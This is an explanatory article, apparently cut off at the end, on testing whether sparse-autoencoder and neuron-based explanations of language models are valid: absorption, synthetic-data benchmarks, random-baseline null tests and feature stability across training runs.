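# Testing whether feature-based explanations of AI models are valid and can signal their own failures

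## What a feature-based explanation claims

A feature-based explanation describes the internal activity of an AI model as a combination of labelled parts, called features. For example, it might list features labelled "negative sentiment", "refund request" and "formal English" as active while a language model processed a customer's complaint. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. This is a white-box approach, which uses a model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count deception that leaves no trace in the output among the cases where internal evidence matters most.

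### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the small open model Gemma-2-2B, this list has 2,304 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a layer has two main components. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that these raw lists are opaque to a human reader.

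The simplest way to read these numbers is one at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Early researchers found some neurons that responded to a single recognisable thing. Others, called polysemantic neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model fired on cat faces and the fronts of cars.

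The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible if each concept has its own direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list of numbers. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and their overlaps cause little trouble as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts. But mixed neurons do not prove superposition, because training can also produce them without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron and four kinds of input, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one kind and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training makes it fire for two.

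In 2026 several researchers reopened the question. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its famous examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's output) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it distinguished passages that fire the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features described below. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could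 still fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes this view. It measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP. The residual stream is harder to read neuron by neuron in any case, because no operation there singles out its individual entries. Labeling a neuron involves the same kinds of claim as labeling a learned direction, so neuron labels need the same tests.

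Most work on feature-based explanations still uses learned directions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that is claimed to stand for one concept. The assumption that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has known exceptions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths, so the same direction had four meanings depending on the vector's length.

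### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a model that itself stays fixed. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its value measures how strongly its feature is present, and it "fires" when that value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

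$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for latent $j$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on an MLP with 512 neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B and set their SAEs to keep between 80 and 320 latents active at a time.

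Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Designers usually fix the length of every $d_j$ at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the latents and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. Some newer designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

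Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the residual (no relation to the residual stream, in spite of the name). Researchers usually report its size through the explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many activations. A value of 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

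The loss does not depend on human concepts or on what the model later does with the activation, so an SAE can reach a low loss even if its latents are meaningless or later layers do not use them.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and predicts that component's output through the same kind of sparse list. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. A transcoder can still produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's.

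Neither tool produces words. To label a latent, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and have a language model write a short description of what those passages share. The label is therefore an inference from a selected sample that largely or entirely leaves out weak firings and texts unlike the collection. Some methods instead describe what the latent does to the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats every such description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

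### Four claims in one label

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate an SAE latent are all glowing film reviews, and the language model writing the labels calls the latent "sentiment". A user may take that label to mean up to four things, none of which guarantees the next. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, call these recoverability (the dictionary recovers real structure), semantic interpretability (the label is right), mechanistic faithfulness (the model being explained computes with the feature) and behavioural utility (the feature helps with some task).

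A latent can satisfy recoverability and still have the wrong label. The direction of the latent labeled "sentiment" may well correspond to something real in the activations that was there before anyone trained an SAE, but it might be words of praise. In that case the latent also fires on "what a wonderful way to lose my luggage" and stays silent on a warm letter that contains no stock compliments.

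Even if the label is right, and the latent tracks positive feeling across reviews, letters and sarcastic complaints, the model may not compute with that latent. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. When a user asks whether a review is favourable, the answer may depend on another direction that carries much the same information. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what the model computes with, so showing that a latent fires accurately does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

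Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on a feature and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature from an activation, and steering adds it. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature is necessary if ablating it makes the concept disappear from the output, sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour, and specific if nothing else changes.

A "sentiment" latent that passes all these tests may still be of little use. In results that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, Li and colleagues amplified a group of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B while the model classified reviews. They scored the model by F1, a measure out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. With one wording of the prompt, the score rose from 45.29 to 82.48, but with another it rose only from 86.43 to 89.39. Simpler tools may also work better than a feature. For detection,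 the main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect a chosen property. Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, which measures how well they rank positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a probe for sentiment has the higher AUC, someone who only wants a sentiment detector has no reason to use the SAE.

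An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, which is the more misleading combination. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a three-number example adapted from work by Makelov and colleagues. To put it in terms of sentiment, suppose a positive review produces the activation (2, 0, 1), a negative one produces (0, 0, 0), and the model's verdict is the sum of the second and third numbers. The verdicts are then 1 and 0, and they differ only because of the third number, since the model ignores the first and the second is zero in both cases. Suppose a candidate "sentiment" feature points equally along the first and second numbers. Copying its value from the positive review into the negative one changes the negative review's activation to (1, 1, 0) and flips its verdict to 1.

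The feature distinguishes the two reviews, and editing it controls the verdict. But the edit worked by carrying a signal from a number the model ignores to one that is normally inactive, and the third number never changed. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model judges sentiment with this feature. The example is invented, and Lamsiyah and colleagues do not suggest that all SAE features behave this way. But it shows that editing a feature can change the model's verdict even if the model does not normally use that feature to reach it.

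### Valid explanations and three ways to fail

One of these claims can be true while another is false, so validity has to be judged claim by claim. Here, an explanation is valid if its stated claim is true for a stated range of inputs and version of the model. For example, "This latent fires on positive English film reviews in the March version" may be valid even if "the model uses this latent to judge sentiment" is not. Neither statement covers Korean product reviews or the version released in June.

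Explanations can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies. First, the label may have been wrong from the start, as with the latent that tracked words of praise. Better tests at the time of labelling would have exposed the mistake. Second, the feature may be real and correctly labelled, but the model does not use it. Such a feature can still serve as a detector, but removing it will not remove the behaviour. Third, the explanation may have been right once but no longer is. Developers keep training their models after release, which can cause feature drift, a change in when a feature fires or in what it does. A probe or feature-based detector that has lost accuracy for this reason is called a stale monitor. Careful labelling cannot prevent this, so the only defence is to test again.

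Two defects of dictionaries complicate the diagnosis. In splitting, one concept is spread over several latents. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" latent that becomes separate latents for "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger dictionary. If sentiment splits into praise for films, food and people, ablating any one of these latents may change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use sentiment. In absorption, a general latent does not fire where a more specific one does. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on the word "short" because a latent for that word already represents its first letter. Absorption is a side effect of the pressure towards sparsity, and it means that a latent's failure to fire is poor evidence that the concept is absent. A "sentiment" latent might not fire on "masterpiece"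 even though another latent represents the positive sentiment.

### Why there is no answer key

These claims are harder to settle because no one can check them against a list of a real model's true features. Training produced whatever structure the model has, and the field has no agreed account of it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They also looked for a single numerical measure of whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

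Even if true features exist, training might not find them. An SAE is identifiable if its training is sure to recover the true dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Barez and colleagues note that classical results guarantee this only when the feature directions are close enough to perpendicular, a condition that large language models probably do not meet.

A dictionary can fail to recover concepts that combine in regular ways, even if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose each review's activation is the sum of a topic direction (film or gadget) and a sentiment direction (positive or negative), and all four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary of those four directions rebuilds every review exactly, using two latents at value 1 for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with one direction for each pairing, such as "positive film review", also has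 four entries and rebuilds every review exactly, but it uses only one latent, at value √2, for a total activity of about 1.41. The dictionary of pairings therefore has the lower loss, even though it has no latent for sentiment alone.

Researchers therefore have to test explanations indirectly. They derive predictions from a claim, such as that the latent will fire on new positive reviews or that ablating it will change the model's verdict, and check whether those predictions hold. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than matching an answer key would be, because a false explanation can lead to the same prediction.

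## Tests on artificial data where the true features are known

Researchers can know the true features if they generate the data themselves. They choose a set of directions as the true features and decide how often each should be present. To make one artificial activation, they draw a few features at random, give each a random strength and add them up. They then train an SAE on millions of these activations, without giving it the chosen directions, and compare its dictionary with those directions.

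Researchers usually compare the learned features with the true ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. These tests measure only whether a method recovers the true features. They cannot show whether labels are correct or explanations are faithful, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe and no language model uses them in its computation.

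### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Earlier tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder task, with 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 active at once. In one version, every feature appeared in 0.625% of the activations. In the other, the frequencies were uneven, as they seem to be in real models, and ranged from about one activation in 16 to about one in 316,000.

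They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK uses a fixed number of latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes the total over a batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own. All four SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which exactly matched the artificial data.

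When the true features occurred equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies were uneven, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, a difference that explained variance alone would not have revealed because it was about 0.71 for all four types.

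This mismatch can occur because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily, so many different combinations add up to nearly the same activation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of latents used for each activation, which leaves fewer possible combinations. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 128 true features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents it kept rose from 20 to 50. On a real model's activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK did little better than versions of itself with partly random components, and they concluded that its lead on artificial data was an artefact of the simple set-up.

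SAEs miss rare features because the training loss is an average over activations. A feature present once in 316,000 activations adds almost nothing to that average, however badly the SAE represents it. Under the uneven frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore fail to represent half of the true features with almost no loss of explained variance. The Matryoshka SAE recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. The bias against rare features matters in any search for unusual behaviour, because the model may seldom represent the concept of interest.

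### How training produces silent exceptions

Absorption is another cause of failure besides rarity. It can spoil even a common feature when another feature implies it, as "short" implies "starts with S".

Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short". Ignoring its other features, the activation for "sun" is $s$. The activation for "short" is $s + t$, because "short" always starts with S. A dictionary with the true features $s$ and $t$ reconstructs "short" with two latents at value 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty.

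Now replace $t$ in the dictionary with a merged direction, also of length 1:

$$d_2 = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This latent alone rebuilds "short", at value √2, with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must stay at zero for "short", which the encoder can achieve by computing $s - t$ instead of $s$. This gives 1 for "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ for "short". Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, so training favours the merged one because its penalty is lower, as it did with the film and gadget reviews. If 20% of activations contain other S-words and 5% contain "short", the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27.

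Training does not have to jump from one dictionary to the other. Suppose the second latent takes over only a fraction $\delta$ of the "starts with S" direction. The cost of "short" is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version of this result in which the merged direction may be longer than 1, and there the cost drops all the way from 2 to 1. SAEs without a penalty have a similar incentive, since a merged latent frees a place for another one within the fixed budget.

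Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only with the first, and changed nothing else. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, while the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

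Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the general feature's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on an activation containing both features at full strength, and did not fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Even when the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present. So even when a latent fires, its value can misrepresent how strongly a concept is present.

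The artificial case isolated the cause of this pattern, which also occurs in real models. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and carried a component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from it. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

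### A larger benchmark with hierarchies

Tests with four features show the mechanism clearly but give little evidence about how whole dictionaries compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature lower in a tree can be present only if the one above it is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features directly under the same parent exclude one another, as "dog" excludes "bird". Some features occur more often than others, and some tend to occur together.

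They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest true feature using F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, peaking at about 0.88 despite their poor reconstruction. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. A simple linear classifier could therefore detect these features from the activations, but the SAEs, which were trained without labels, failed to separate them cleanly.

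The Matching Pursuit SAE had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. This type of SAE chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions so that they overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between features. This opposite movement is stronger evidence against using explained variance to judge recovery than a gap between the two numbers would be.

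Some blending may have been inevitable, because 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that training encourages a narrow SAE to blend features, and argue that this is the problem designers need to solve. A shortage of latents does not explain every failure, though, since three of the four SAE types tested by Korznikov and colleagues failed even with one latent for every true feature.

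That experiment may also have been too hard because its feature directions were unusually crowded. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a random direction's largest overlap with any of the others is roughly $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. This gives about 0.28 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 0.11 for SynthSAEBench, and 0.09 for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their own features occurred independently of one another. Correlations and hierarchies do make recovery harder, but the recovery rate of 7–9% could still be too low for a real model, where directions are less crowded.

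These tests also disagree on which SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.31 at 20 active latents, against 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first among the types they tried, which did not include plain TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that recovery percentages depend on the generator, the SAE type and the matching rule, so there is no common recovery rate.

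### Checking benchmark scores against the true answers

Known features also make it possible to test the tests. Researchers compare SAEs for real models with scores that are supposed to stand in for the missing answer key, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three scores from the standard suite, SAEBench, on the artificial data:

- Sparse probing trains a probe on only the few latents that are most informative about a concept. High accuracy suggests that the concept sits in a small number of latents.
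- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and measures whether probes for related classes survive.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

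Chanin wrote artificial versions of these tasks, such as detecting whether feature number 1,347 is present, and ran them on 35 SAEs of five types. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality as the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true features matched to them. The table gives the rank correlation between score and quality for features that the SAEs had room to learn. A value of +1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order of quality, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

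| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

When SCR removed 500 latents, SAEs with better directions tended to get worse scores. At the usual setting of 10, the correlation is positive, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths still scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE holds the unwanted attribute in one or two latents, so most of the other latents removed carry information the probe needs.

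TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting of 10. The correlation was higher (+0.42) on features that the SAEs had no room to learn. Chanin included these features as a control, and a sound score should show no correlation on them. When quality was measured by how accurately the latents fired, instead of how well their directions matched, the correlation was negative at all three settings.

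Sparse probing performed best. Its correlation reached +0.87 for concepts defined as combinations of known features, which may be closer to how human concepts map onto a model. But its scores saturate easily, so a dictionary can score near-perfectly even when its directions are quite inaccurate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

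The exact correlations depend on how the artificial data are generated. When Chanin changed how often features occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation for SCR at its usual setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each of these variants had only five trained SAEs and a single run, so the individual values are rough. The check also could not cover scores that depend on written labels or on editing a language model's answers, because the artificial data contain no labels or answers.

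### What a failure on artificial data proves

The firmest conclusion from these experiments is that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and Korznikov and colleagues provided several. A success proves much less, as TopK's near-perfect result and later collapse show.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE which fails on their artificial data has little hope on a real model, because they built the data from sparse linear features, the structure that SAEs assume. This is a reasonable way to filter new designs, and their benchmark does reproduce patterns known from real models, such as the gap between SAEs and probes. But failure on the benchmark does not guarantee failure on a real model, because real data could be easier in some respects, for instance if its features are less crowded.

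They also conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption that concepts are linear directions. This must be true for the artificial data, which were built to satisfy that assumption, but it does not follow for real models. Hewitt's vector is one known exception to the assumption, and there may be others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that there may be "unknown unknowns" they never thought to include. If an SAE performs badly on a real model, the fault may lie with its training, the linear assumption or both, and tests on the artificial data cannot show which.

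## Random baselines, repeated training and benchmark reliability

Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, but they can still check whether a test can detect a bad SAE. In a null test, they take an SAE that cannot have learned the model's features properly, because some of its parts are random, and score it the same way as a fully trained one. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, the partly random SAE should score badly. If it scores almost as well as the trained SAE, the high score is weak evidence that the trained SAE has learned anything real.

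### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran null tests on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, and three baselines on the same data:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, so the SAE can still learn when each latent should fire.
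- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, so chance determines which inputs excite each latent. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

Besides explained variance, they used three scores. Label quality is the accuracy with which a language model, given only a latent's label, predicts which passages make the latent fire. Sparse probing here uses the single most informative latent for each concept. Causal editing uses a benchmark called RAVEL. For example, researchers might copy latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan and still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other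 facts unchanged.

In the headline results, the best baseline scored close to the fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the best baseline was not the same one for every measure. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
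|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline did as well as the fully trained SAEs on every score. Across both models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. The paper's statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because with only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference does not show that two SAEs perform equally well.

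The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which supplied the figures for label quality and causal editing, is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions starting within 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, so it almost certainly cannot represent that feature accurately. It can still represent a blurred version. If $u$ is a direction's random starting point and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, training can move the direction to

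$$0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

which obeys the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. Under this limit the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These are small losses, so most of the score does not depend on well-learned directions.

Label quality and sparse probing depend only on when the latents fire, not on their directions. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent received another latent's direction. Label quality stayed at 0.79 and sparse probing at 0.86, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The two frozen-decoder baselines therefore leave intact the part of the SAE that these two metrics measure. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer baseline for both metrics, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had a label quality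 above 0.7. Its sparse probing score of 0.64 was still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, because among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

Chanin also made a completely random SAE with the same average number of active latents. It scored worse than the trained SAE on all six tests in the SAEBench suite, including 0.74 against 0.86 for sparse probing and 0.69 against 0.79 for label quality. These tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, but readers could mistake the random SAE's scores for weak success if the baseline isn't reported.

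The editing score has a similar problem, because an edit that changes nothing can still score about 0.5 by leaving every other fact intact. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen baselines failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and a sparse probing score of exactly 0.50. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type.

These results show that good scores on the standard tests are not enough evidence that an SAE has learned features. They do not show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each score.

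### Models with random weights

Another null test randomises the model instead of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that using random SAE parts tests whether a score depends on a learned dictionary, while using a random model tests whether the score depends on anything the model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the second, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they also fed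 the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and measured how well the labels predicted when the latents fired. In the larger models, the AUC was similar for trained and random versions, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This difference in the smallest models fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

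The labels from random models are not necessarily wrong. A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers preserve much of the pattern in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$, random or not, gives

$$W \sum_j z_j d_j = \sum_j z_j\,(W d_j)$$

The same few items are present at the same strengths, but in new directions. So an SAE can find a latent that fires on the word "lock", and the label "the word lock" will predict its firing very well. The label accurately describes the text without describing anything the model learned. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

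Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models that the label scores did not show. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents at all depths mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The measure is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the control with random inputs also had a wide spread. But the difference supports Heap and colleagues' caveat that SAEs may well capture learned structure in trained models, even though average label scores do not prove it.

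### Training the same SAE again

If a feature belongs to the model rather than to one SAE training run, a second SAE trained from a different random start should also find it. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features were shared between such runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear when training is repeated. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. All 96 received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few features were near that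 average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The proportion of unstable features depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents had fewer than 1% unstable features, but they explained less variance. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

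Stable and unstable features differ in several ways:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Labels for unstable features typically describe spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Stable features more often have labels such as "reflexive pronouns" or "words related to peace and calmness". Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 out of 100 features into the two groups.

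Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. Because they activate less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and the prediction error still rose much less. But prediction error, like reconstruction error, is an average that rare features barely affect, so a small effect is not a reason to ignore a feature in a safety investigation.

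The geometry of unstable features suggests that they are more than noise. If many of a model's true features lie in a single plane, many different sets of axes can describe that plane, and each set may reconstruct the activations about equally well. Different random starts then lead to different axes, so the individual directions change from run to run even though the plane stays the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen, using an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in one plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover the plane itself. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the space they spanned in one run described the unstable features in other runs well.

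The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial case. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and a region that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a random direction. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not apply to every unstable feature. Where it does apply, a label on a single latent describes an arbitrary choice of axis, and an explanation should refer to the whole group of features.

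Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which label scores failed to do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels could still score highly. Lamsiyah and colleagues note, however, that a feature's reappearance across runs doesn't prove it is meaningful. In the earlier film and gadget example, repeated runs could easily produce the same dictionary of pairings.

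### The atomic features theory

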